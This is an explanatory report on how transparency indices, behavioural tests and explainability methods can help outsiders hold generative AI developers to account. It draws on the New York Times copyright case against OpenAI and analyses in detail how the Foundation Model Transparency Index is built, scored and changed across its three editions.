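# Transparency Indices and Explainability Methods for Generative AI as Tools for Outside Accountability

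## What transparency, explainability and accountability mean for generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Most generative AI products run on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that the company that trained it, or others, can adapt to many uses. The equivalent term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model". The company that trains and releases a foundation model is its developer. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are among the best known.

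Outsiders can learn about a model from what its developer publishes or from the model itself. Transparency concerns what the developer publishes. Researchers measure it with transparency indices, such as *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which use a fixed list of questions to score developers on what they make public. Explainability is the attempt to say why a model produced an output, in terms that a person can check. It includes interpretability, the study of a model's internals. Much of the interest in both comes from people who want to hold developers to account, a phrase that is usually used too loosely.

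### Accountability as a relation

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. The definition is deliberately narrow, as Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wrote it with the institutions of the European Union in mind, but writers on AI have since adopted it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), for example, treats developers as actors, and courts, supervisors and auditors as forums.

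Each element of the definition rules something out. A developer that posts a long report on its website has informed the public, but no particular forum has examined the report or can demand a better one, which is why Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability. Answering a researcher's letter as a favour isn't accountability either, because the developer has no obligation to answer. The same is true if the developer faces no possible consequences whatever it answers. Consequences can include bad publicity as well as fines, and they may come from a different body than the one that asked the questions, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to act.

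"Explain" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. A developer owes a forum an explanation of its own conduct, such as why it released a model when it did and what it knew about the risks. Interpretability researchers try to explain what caused a model's output. A developer could fully explain its conduct while having little idea why its model wrote a particular sentence. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), scholars who apply the relational definition to algorithms regard transparency and explainability as necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Explainability would certainly help, but calling it necessary seems too strong, since a court can find a company liable for a harmful product without anyone tracing the mechanism.

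The definition also needs some adjustment when the actor is a private company. A minister answers to parliament because parliament delegated power to the minister, but nobody delegated power to an AI developer, so its duty to answer has to come from a law, a contract or its own promise. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party to the relation, with courts often acting as arbiter when people claim a system harmed them.

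### Conduct, behaviour and computation

An outsider's questions about generative AI concern one of three things. The first is the company's conduct, such as which data it collected, which tests it ran and who approved the release. The second is the model's behaviour, meaning the outputs it produces for given inputs. The third is the computation inside the model that turns those inputs into outputs.

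A transparency index assesses a developer's conduct indirectly, by scoring what the developer has published about it. Some index questions concern the model's behaviour, such as whether the developer reports tests for a given risk, but even these give credit for reporting the tests. A behavioural test examines the model's behaviour directly, by sending prompts and recording the answers, and requires only ordinary access to the product. The results apply only to those prompts and do not show why the model answered as it did. Explanation methods examine the model's computation, and many of them need access to its internals, which developers of closed models rarely grant.

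Asking whether a developer trained its model on a given newspaper's articles is one way to compare the three. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in December 2023. According to Akin Gump's *New York Times Accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of Copyright Infringement* (2023), the complaint alleges something about each object: that OpenAI used unauthorised copies of Times articles for training (conduct), that the models' parameters contain "memorized" copies (the inside of the model), and that the models output reproductions of the articles (behaviour). Proving one allegation would not automatically prove the others.

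### How a language model works

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer first mixes information between positions in the text, so that the list for "bank" can reflect a "river" six words earlier. It then transforms each list separately. The lists a layer computes for a given text are called its activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

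The model computes each layer's lists from the previous layer's using arithmetic with a fixed set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, has about 70 billion of them. They start out random. During training, the developer's software feeds in real text, has the model predict each next token, and measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. The software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. Over many such steps, the probability might rise to 0.25 and the error fall to 1.39. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold grammar, facts, styles and the exact wording of some passages. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of answers turns the text predictor into an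 assistant. Once training ends, the weights no longer change, and only the activations vary with the prompt.

Meta and several other developers let anyone download their models' weights. With enough hardware, a person who has the weights can compute the probabilities that the model assigns after any prompt, but she still cannot explain why it assigns them. No programmer chose the weights with a purpose in mind, so they come without the comments and design documents that accompany ordinary source code. A single weight has no meaning by itself, because it helps compute many unrelated outputs and its effect depends on the activations that reach it, which in turn depend on the prompt. The layers also contain non-linear steps, so nobody can study the weights one by one and add up the results. Running the model only shows what it does with one prompt at a time. To understand the model, she would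 need a shorter explanation that also holds for prompts nobody has tried.

Research on memorisation shows how hard it is to read a model's weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce the first Harry Potter novel, over 300 pages, nearly word for word. The model's weights were public and contained the book in some form, but the researchers had to establish that the book was there by having the model generate text and comparing it with the original.

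### The outside actors and what they need to know

Outsiders have different decisions to make, so a document that serves one may be useless to another. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that some readers care about the model, some about the whole system that a company builds around it, and some about the corporation. They add that test scores that inform a researcher probably mean little to an investor or a policymaker. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on corporate disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so both have an interest in more reporting.

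| Outside actor | What it has to decide | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Whether a developer or model meets stated criteria | The developer's records, and enough about its tests to repeat them |
| Regulator | Whether a developer broke a rule, and which rules to write | What the developer tested, found and did about it, in a form that allows comparison between companies |
| Researcher | Whether a claim about a model is true | Methods and data in enough detail to reproduce the result, and access to the model |
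| Journalist | What the public ought to hear about | Internal documents, incidents, and behaviour that a reader can recognise |
| Customer | Whether to rely on the model for a given job | How often it fails at that job, and what becomes of the data sent to it |
| Court | Whether this defendant wronged this plaintiff | Particular facts: which works, which copies, what harm |

Their powers differ even more than their needs. A court can order a company to hand over evidence, and so can a regulator where the law allows it. Researchers and journalists can question and judge a company, but they depend on others to impose any consequence beyond embarrassment. Customers can switch to a comparable product if one exists, which hurts the company if enough of them do it. An organisation that answers to several forums with conflicting standards faces what Bovens calls the "problem of many eyes". He also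 describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who within an organisation did what. With generative AI, this second problem extends across several organisations, since one may collect the data, another train the model and a third sell the product.

### Did the developer train on the newspaper?

The Times's case shows what each tool can add and how slowly answers arrive. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of 2 November 2026, the court in New York had not ruled on the parties' requests to decide central issues without a trial. The Times and the other news publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works. The main legal dispute is over fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, but that dispute depends on the factual question about training data.

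Disclosure should be the easy way to answer the question, because it concerns what the developer did and the developer has the records. But OpenAI withheld all details of "dataset construction" from its technical report on GPT-4, as Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2023, and none of the ten companies in their index that year earned credit for disclosing the copyright status of its data. Litigation has since revealed more. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, OpenAI told the court that it had trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public index of billions of web pages, and that some of those pages contained news articles. It still referred to its use of the publishers' works as "alleged". In October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI added that it had applied a blocklist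 to filter out the publishers' domains.

An outsider can check part of this because Common Crawl is public. *The Data Wall Is Here* restates the Times's complaint, which ranks nytimes.com third among all sources in a filtered 2019 snapshot, with over 100 million tokens. But an outsider has to take OpenAI's word for what its own filters removed, and from which date. A blocklist of domains would in any case miss copies of the same articles on other websites.

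Testing starts from the model's output. If a model reproduces a long passage of an article word for word, it very probably saw that passage in training. Cooper gives the field's minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, which makes a lucky match unlikely. If a model that never saw the passage had an even chance of getting each next token right, it would get five in a row once in 32 attempts, and fifty in a row about once in a quadrillion. The rule is weaker for boilerplate, which is easier to predict. At 90 per cent per token, a run of fifty comes up about once in 200 attempts. The tester must also keep the passage out of the prompt, where the chatbot could simply copy it, and rule out ChatGPT's web browsing, which can fetch a live article that played no part in training.

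In the September filing, OpenAI reported that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 verbatim reproductions. The longest runs it cites from the analyses of chats are 29 and 43 words, so only one of the two clears Cooper's bar. Experts for three of the publisher groups tried to extract the works with over 250 million prompts, using some models that the public cannot use. By OpenAI's account, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of those publishers' works. These figures come from a defendant, and they matter for the dispute about whether ChatGPT replaces the newspaper. They are much weaker evidence about training than their size suggests, because a model can train on an article without memorising it, and can memorise text that no prompt happens to bring out. One long match is therefore stronger evidence than a thousand failed attempts,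 and researchers already have such matches. Cooper describes work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who retrained ChatGPT slightly through a service OpenAI offers to the public and got it to emit pieces of New York Times articles. Even that shows only that the text was in the training data, since the developer may have taken it from the newspaper's site or from a copy elsewhere.

Explanation methods could in principle help with the allegation that the model contains copies, which is the allegation testing handles worst. If an analyst could show that the model produced a passage by reproducing stored wording rather than assembling likely phrases from the prompt, a match shorter than 37 words might become credible evidence. Methods that trace an output back to particular training examples would help even more, but they require access to those examples, which an outsider in this dispute would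 first have to get from OpenAI.

A much simpler method, for anyone with access to the training data, is to search it. The publishers allege that OpenAI could do this all along, and they asked the judge to penalise the company for concealing for two years that it had tools to look for their content in the data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The court's power to extract evidence is better documented than this allegation. It ordered OpenAI to give the publishers the 20 million conversations, despite the objection of OpenAI (2025) that the scale of the disclosure was far out of proportion. Internal messages were also disclosed. In one, quoted in Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called its models "particularly good at predicting text of news articles". The public sees less of the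 evidence than the judge does, and PPC Land reported that redactions cover much of what each side considers its strongest material.

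## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index is built and scored

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they choose to publish. Most outsiders have to rely on this information, though The New York Times got records from OpenAI through a court. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT apply the same 100 questions to every developer they score and give one point for each adequate public answer, so a score of 40 means they judged 40 answers adequate.

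Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) spent a year producing the third edition of the index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They wrote the questions from January to March 2025, had outside researchers review them, contacted companies in late April and assembled a report on each company in May and June. They scored the reports over the summer, discussed the scores with the companies until September, and published in December.

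### The hundred questions

The team calls each question an indicator. Each has a name, a short definition, notes on what earns the point, and an example of a passing answer. The indicators are grouped into three domains, which range from the resources used to build a model to the people who use it.

| Domain | Topics and number of indicators | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (34) | Data acquisition 12, data processing 3, data properties 5, compute (the hardware and computation used in training) 9, methods 3, other resources 2 | How much water did the final training run use? |
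| Model (30) | Model information 4, access 4, capabilities 4, risks 5, mitigations 5, release 8 | Which outside parties tested the model before release? |
| Downstream (36) | Usage data 5, impact 7, monitoring after release 7, model behaviour policy 4, downstream mitigations 5, acceptable use policy 5, accountability 3 | How often does the developer enforce its usage policy? |

Each indicator is worth one point, which a developer either earns or doesn't, and the developer's score is the sum of its points. Publishing terms of use therefore counts as much as disclosing train-test overlap, the share of a test's questions that also appeared in the training data. All 13 companies in the 2025 edition earned the point for terms of use, which they have good commercial and legal reasons to publish anyway. None earned the point for train-test overlap, which matters a great deal for interpreting test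 scores because a model can do well on questions it was trained on.

Weighting every indicator equally also gives some topics more influence on the total than others. Data acquisition contributes up to twelve points and risks up to five, because the team wrote more indicators about data. Any other scheme would require the team to judge how much each indicator matters, for example whether disclosing water use should count as much as disclosing a biosecurity test, so equal weighting is probably the easiest choice to defend. But for a reader who cares mainly about risk, the scores on the risk indicators are more useful than the total.

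The team rewrote most of the questions for 2025. Nine are unchanged, 36 derive from older ones and 55 are new. One reason for the rewrite was that developers could earn points too easily. The old rules gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", and the team came to think it useless to be told that a language model can do "text generation". Developers must now list the capabilities they specifically worked on in the last phase of training. They must also publish code and prompts for tests that outsiders should be able to repeat. The team relaxed other questions that almost nobody had answered, for example by asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. The reviewers of the new questions included Nathan Lambert, who had criticized the first edition in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*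 (2023).

### Choosing companies and collecting answers

Of the 23 companies the team contacted, seven agreed to write their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team wrote reports for six others it thought too important to leave out. It chose Anthropic and xAI for their position at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Mistral to represent Europe, and Midjourney to represent image generators. The remaining ten received no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined, and the reasons given ranged from not being an AI developer to being too busy.

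A company that refuses to take part can't predict whether it will be scored. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft submitted a report, but only Anthropic received a score. The team chose which companies to score by judgement rather than a fixed threshold, so the average over the 13 companies is not an industry average. Each score also covers only one flagship model per company as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5.

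The seven participating companies had four weeks to answer, with up to two more on request. The team publishes the reports, so a company could earn points by disclosing information in them for the first time. For the six companies that did not participate, team members searched company websites, code repositories, technical papers and regulatory filings. They counted only what a company had published itself, not what journalists had uncovered.

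The team also had an AI agent search for the same information on those six companies. It built the agent on Claude 4, a model from Anthropic, which was one of the six. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten searches on the company's own sites and read any PDFs it found. Team members then compared its findings with their own:

| Indicators per company (out of 100) | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
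| Agent missed information that the team found | 8 | 4 to 16 |
| Agent found information that the team missed | 13 | 8 to 17 |

The agent did best on downstream questions, whose answers are scattered across many policy pages. It added almost nothing on upstream questions, which require close reading of a few technical documents. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts had to sort through its output. Wan and colleagues state that no AI system determined any published score.

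This comparison raises more concern about the human searchers than about the agent. The people who wrote the questions overlooked relevant information on about one indicator in eight. Not all of that information would have changed a score, and the team doesn't report how many scores it did change. Still, human searches clearly miss things, which makes companies look more secretive than they are.

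### From an answer to a point

The indicator on training hardware is a useful example because its rule is short and leaves little room for judgment. The developer must disclose "the amount and type" of "the primary hardware used to build the model". According to the notes, the amount must be precise to one significant figure, and a developer gets no point for naming the hardware it generally uses without tying it to the model in question, or for giving the type of chip without the number. The sample answer is "Our model was trained using 1000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs."

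IBM passed by disclosing that it had trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 H100 chips. Its answer appears in the *IBM Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published with the index. Meta failed because it disclosed that training Llama 4 had taken 7.38 million H100 hours, but not how many chips it had used. A year earlier, Meta had disclosed both figures for an older model, which it trained on 16,000 A100s.

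The total chip-hours in Meta's answer are a better measure of how much computation went into the model than a count of chips, since 768 chips could have run for a week or a year. But this indicator is about the number of chips, and the scorers cannot give half a point. Binary scoring makes the rules easier to apply consistently, though it gives a partial answer the same score as no answer.

Even IBM's pass required a somewhat lenient reading of the rule about "the given model". Stanford CRFM (2025) lists Granite 3.3 as the company's flagship, but IBM's answer concerns Granite 3.0. IBM explains elsewhere in its report that a point release can be a newly fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so the scorers presumably accepted the hardware used for the original. That seems reasonable, though a stricter scorer could have rejected the answer.

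### Points for not knowing

A developer that rents its computers may not know how much electricity a training run used. For 2025, the team introduced a rule that lets a developer earn the point by disclosing that it lacks the information and naming the party it depends on for it. Under the notes for energy, carbon and water, the developer must also specify what it lacks and why. An answer such as "we cannot estimate our energy use because our cloud provider, X, does not give us power readings" should therefore earn the point. AI21 Labs, which rents its computers, wrote only that its compute providers have "active sustainability and carbon offset programs", and it earned no environmental points.

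This rule is defensible, because an outsider who learns which company has the figure knows whom to ask next, and it would be unfair to penalize a developer for another company's silence. But the developer gets as much credit as if the figure were public.

IBM, for example, earned four of the five points for usage data without publishing any count of queries. It received three of them, for the channels that supply such data, the amount of usage and the kinds of use, by stating that it has no access to data on how outsiders use Granite. The fourth was for its data retention policy. Yet IBM owns and operates watsonx.ai, one of the main services offering the model, and attributes its lack of access to its own terms and conditions. There may be good privacy reasons for those terms.

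The scorers did not always accept a developer's claim that it lacked the data. They denied IBM the point for the indicator on naming its five largest enterprise users, reasoning that it could have ranked its customers by revenue. That is sensible, but under the published notes for this indicator, any developer that indicates it has no access to enterprise usage data should receive the point. The scorers therefore still have to use a good deal of judgement in applying the written rules.

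Secrecy required by a contract gets similar treatment. IBM, which licenses data from a supplier called Webhose, said its contract forbids it to disclose what it pays, and it received the point. Google declined to disclose how much computation it had used, arguing that the number could help competitors and attackers, and received no point. A developer bound by a confidentiality clause is perhaps in a different position from one that prefers not to disclose, but developers negotiate these clauses, and a large developer can presumably often get the wording it wants.

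Developers can also earn points by admitting that they do not do something. The notes allow this for risk thresholds (the level of danger at which a developer would delay a release), programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, and procedures for reporting them. This is right for an index of transparency, because such admissions inform the public, but it means that a high score need not indicate a careful developer. One admission can earn several points. IBM stated that it had acquired no new human-generated data, which earned it the points on the sources of such data, the instructions to the workers and the workers' pay.

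The oddest case concerns mitigations, the changes a developer makes to a model to reduce its risks. To earn the point for mitigation efficacy, a developer must publish risk scores from before and after these changes, or report that it does not mitigate risk in this way. IBM answered that it doesn't measure risk beforehand because the tests don't suit the model at that stage, and the scorers gave it the point. IBM repeated this answer word for word on the next indicator, about whether outsiders can reproduce the evaluation, but the scorers denied it the point, citing a slightly narrower exception. Wan and colleagues then count IBM among only three companies that disclose evaluations of how effective their mitigations are, so readers who don't check IBM's report will think it took a measurement that it said it hadn't taken.

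### How far the scorers agree

Two team members independently scored every indicator for every company, a total of 1,300 decisions. They agreed on 1,162 of them (89.4%) and settled the other 138 by discussion. The agreement rate in both earlier editions was about 85%.

Raw agreement overstates reliability, because two people who award points at random will agree fairly often. Suppose that each scorer awards a point 41% of the time, the average rate in the final scores, without looking at the answers. Both award it in 0.41 × 0.41 = 16.8% of cases, and both withhold it in 0.59 × 0.59 = 34.8%. They agree by luck about 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the scorers actually covered:

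κ = (0.894 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 41% average is slightly too high for this calculation, because the two scorers worked before the companies had replied, when the average was closer to 31%. At that rate, chance agreement rises to 57% and kappa falls to about 0.75. Either kappa is good for a task that involves interpreting corporate prose.

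Small differences between companies' scores are less reliable. The 138 disagreements average between ten and eleven per company. Many would have cancelled out, since the same scorer was not always the stricter one, but a two-point gap like the one between Google (41) and Amazon (39) is still too small to mean much. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the rules themselves are sound. Both scorers belonged to the team that wrote the rules and would tend to share its interpretation of them. Two outsiders using only the published notes might well agree less, particularly on answers like IBM's about enterprise users.

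The team discloses that the Stanford centre housing the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. According to Wan and colleagues, the partnerships did not affect the results and the scores were final before Klyman left. Because IBM came first with 95 points, outsiders have some reason to check whether the partnership affected its score. They can do so in part by reading the justification the team published for each of IBM's points.

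### What the companies' replies add

After provisional scoring, the team sent each company its scored report, including companies that had not written their own. Companies had a week to respond initially, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, about a quarter of the average final score. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points.

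These gains could have three explanations. The team may have missed a document that the company then pointed out in its reply. The company may have meant the right thing but expressed it badly. Or it may have published something new after seeing where it was losing points. Wan and colleagues do not say how many of the 9.71 points came from each. The 2024 reports, such as Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), noted beside each answer whether the disclosure was new, but IBM's 2025 report does not.

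The human searchers had missed so much that their errors surely account for part of the rise. Companies' effort probably accounts for much of it too. The team had supplied sample answers with the questions for the first time, and it noticed that nearly all of IBM's answers copied the samples' format. A company that assigns someone to the job for a few weeks can use the samples as a guide to answering the questions.

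It is similarly unclear why the reports that the team wrote itself scored about half as much as those that companies wrote. Companies that don't report may be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this on six indicators that require a company to have released something public, such as its code or terms of use, so writing a report gives little advantage. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The others therefore seem less open, but the gap is much smaller than in the full index, which suggests that much of the overall difference comes from taking part. With only six indicators, this can only be a rough guide.

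Rewarding effort can benefit the public. A company that publishes its energy use to earn a point still makes that information available, and the team openly hopes to change what companies disclose as well as measure it. But rewarding effort also makes the score a poor guide to how open a company is when unprompted. Comparing scores is even riskier when one company wrote its own report and the other did not. Anthropic and DeepSeek fall in between, since they wrote no report but responded to the team's draft.

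### What nobody checks

The scorers decide whether an answer meets the written criteria. They do not inspect the data centre, the contracts or the training logs, so a false answer in the right units would earn the same point as a true one.

IBM's report illustrates this because it contains enough numbers to compare. The company stated that training Granite 3.0 8B took 832,102 GPU-hours, the total running time of all the chips. Multiplying this by the work a chip did per hour gives IBM's figure for computation, 5.66 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Multiplying the same hours by the power of a chip and an allowance for the data centre's overheads gives 757 megawatt-hours of energy. IBM then used the energy figure to calculate 295 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2.1 million litres of water. The arithmetic is correct, but all four figures, and the points IBM received for them, depend on the number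 of GPU-hours, which comes from IBM's own records.

That number is at least plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Eight billion parameters and the 12 trillion tokens IBM reports give 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which is very close. An outsider can confirm the number of parameters by downloading the model, but has to rely on IBM for the number of tokens.

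The duration fits less well. At 768 chips running around the clock, 832,102 GPU-hours take about 45 days, but IBM reported 120. Long pauses or stretches in which only some of the chips were running could explain the difference, and nothing here suggests that IBM made anything up. But IBM's answer doesn't include the explanation an auditor would have asked for, and the scorers still awarded the points for both the hardware and the duration.

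She might also have asked about the human data. IBM's claim that it acquired no new human-generated data appears next to a list of suppliers that includes Scale, which the notes mention as a possible source of such data. IBM also describes one training stage as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which normally relies on people's ratings of answers. IBM's answer is correct if it used only ratings that already existed, but readers of the index cannot tell whether it did.

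When an indicator concerns testing, the developer can choose the test. IBM reported its risk results on AttaQ, a set of prompts that its own research division had published. The prompts and the model's weights are public, so others can rerun the test. No other company in the index made that possible for its risk evaluations. Rerunning it would show whether IBM reported its scores correctly, but not whether AttaQ is a good measure of danger. IBM also named an audit firm, Schellman, that had access to its training data as part of a certification. This earned IBM the point for giving a third party access, which did not depend on what Schellman found.

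None of the 100 indicators covers research into a model's internals, including whether the developer has studied its activations, what it found there, or whether it can explain a particular output. The nearest is "intermediate tokens", which covers whether users can see the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. That text is also an output, and it may not reflect the computation behind the answer. Another indicator requires a description of the model's architecture detailed enough for an outsider to build the same structure. IBM satisfied it with a configuration file, which specifies how the layers fit together but contains none of the weights.

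The point for releasing a model's weights is probably the most useful one in the index for anyone who wants to examine the model independently. Five of the 13 companies earned it: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta.

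## What three editions of the transparency index show

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Some developers did withdraw information, but most of the drop comes from a change in which companies the team scored. The title of the team's latest announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), presents the drop as developers becoming less open. The 2025 edition was still the newest on the index's website in late July 2026.

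### The 2025 scores

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition, and Midjourney and xAI share last place with 14. The companies fall into three clusters. IBM, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) average 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba score between 26 and 46 and average 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI average 15. The overall average of 41 is higher than the median of 35, which is OpenAI's score, largely because of IBM.

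On average, companies earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points (27%), 13.8 of the 30 model points (46%) and 17.8 of the 36 downstream points (49%). Upstream scores ranged from all 34 points for IBM to none for Midjourney and Mistral. Wan and colleagues infer that upstream secrecy is largely a company's own choice, since nothing in the industry prevents a developer from answering. Nothing prevented IBM, but it may also have had little to lose by answering. IBM puts the total cost of its Granite model at $10 million, and competitors presumably have less to gain from its methods than from those of OpenAI or Google.

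### What almost nobody discloses

Companies are most secretive about their training data. They earned 15% of the points for the properties of their data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. Five disclosed the size. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licenses, although journalists have reported on many licensing deals. Copyright lawsuits such as the one brought by the Times give developers a reason to say little.

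Companies earned 26% of the points for compute. Nine named their suppliers of computing power, which is easy to disclose, but only IBM and Writer published how much computation the final training run used. Ten disclosed nothing about environmental impact. Developers disclose the least about computation for the models that probably used the most, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

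Companies averaged 25% on usage data, but this overstates how much they disclosed. Writer earned all five points and IBM four, though both told the team that they lack key information from the businesses that run their models. The other eleven companies averaged 13%. No company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic came closest to describing use, with an analysis of one million consumer conversations. Impact, which covers who uses a model and in which products, scored 29%.

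Published test results are hard to check. Twelve companies published results on their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and no company disclosed the overlap between training and test data. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Good capability scores help sell a model, whereas a published risk could be cited in a lawsuit.

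Companies scored highest on protections for downstream users (75%), release practices (69%) and acceptable use policies (69%). Customers need much of this information, and terms and policies also help a company's lawyers.

### Why scores rose in 2024

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported 2023 scores ranging from 12 for Amazon to 54 for Meta, based on public information the team had searched for itself. Seven months later, the team used the same 100 questions but asked companies to write the reports, and 14 did. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This added 14.2 points to the average score, about two thirds of the 21-point rise. The remaining seven points probably come from a combination of documents that the 2023 search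 had missed, material published between the editions, and a different set of companies.

The team assessed three companies on the same model in both editions, so neither the model nor the questions can explain their gains. OpenAI's score for GPT-4 rose by one point and Meta's for Llama 2 by six. AI21 Labs' score for Jurassic-2 rose by 50 points, from 25 to 75, because the company disclosed much that it had not published before. AI21 then advertised the score as evidence of its models' reliability, which the index doesn't measure. The advertisement does suggest why a small company might make the effort to disclose more.

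The new information varied in value. The largest share concerned the people who label and write training data, where scores rose from 17% to 50%. But several companies earned these points by stating that they used no outside labour. Among the eleven that made no such statement, the score was 36%, and only Stability AI both used outside workers and published their wages. The company Writer made more substantial disclosures, reporting that it trained on 1,024 chips for 74 days and used 812 megawatt-hours of energy. An auditor would still have had a question, because that many chips running for 74 days would total 1.8 million chip-hours, about twice the 910,000 that Writer reported.

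The improvement also did not extend to the most contested topics. Stanford CRFM (2024) found no real progress in transparency about the copyright status of data, how well companies' guardrails work, or how people use the models. Scores for access to training data even fell from 20% to 7%.

### How much of the 2025 fall is real

Nine companies have scores in both 2024 and 2025. The table gives their totals, some of which are calculated from the year-to-year changes that Wan and colleagues report.

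| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 | Wrote its own 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
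| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |
| Average of the nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

These nine fell by about six points on average, compared with 17 for the index as a whole. The other eleven points come from companies joining and leaving. The five developers that the team last scored in 2024 (Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and BigCode, a research collaboration backed by Hugging Face and ServiceNow) averaged about 63 that year. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Nobody had scored them before, so their results can't show that they became more secretive.

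All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. The average score of the seven that did so in both years fell only from 56.0 to 54.1, because IBM and Writer made large gains. The other five all lost points.

The questions changed too, and only nine of the 100 stayed the same. Those nine can account for at most nine points of any company's change, so at least 20 of the 29 points that Meta lost, and at least 28 of Mistral's 37, must come from rewritten or new questions. Stricter wording surely explains some of this, but a company can also lose points by withdrawing information that a rewritten question covers. Some changes made points easier to earn. IBM benefited from the new credit for admitting that another company holds the information, and probably from the sample answers.

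Mistral's scores were also for different models. Its 2024 score was for Mistral 7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and its 2025 score was for Medium 3, whose weights are closed. Companies chose which model to submit in 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues warned then that a company might pick its most transparent one. Mistral's 37-point drop therefore reflects a different model, different questions and the lack of a company report, and the total score doesn't show how much each contributed.

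The best evidence of real withdrawal is therefore in particular facts that companies used to disclose:

- **AI21 Labs** published the computation used to train its 2024 model (6 × 10²³ operations), the energy (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and the carbon emissions (200 to 300 tonnes). It gave none of these for its 2025 model. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data.
- **OpenAI** named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. Its description of how it enforces its usage policies shrank from a paragraph on reviewers, automated detection and bans to little more than a remark that the model can refuse some image requests.
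- **Meta** published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of content the model should avoid. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and no equivalent list.

These withdrawals are real regardless of the merits of the new questions. But Wan and colleagues present them as examples. A proper test would count every withdrawal and every new disclosure on the questions that stayed the same, of which there are only nine.

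Participation is another sign that doesn't depend on the wording of questions. Bommasani and colleagues report on the index's website that 74% of the companies they contacted agreed to write reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The team contacted a somewhat different list of companies each time, which weakens the comparison. But Microsoft and Stability AI had both written reports in 2024, and in 2025 Microsoft declined and Stability AI didn't reply.

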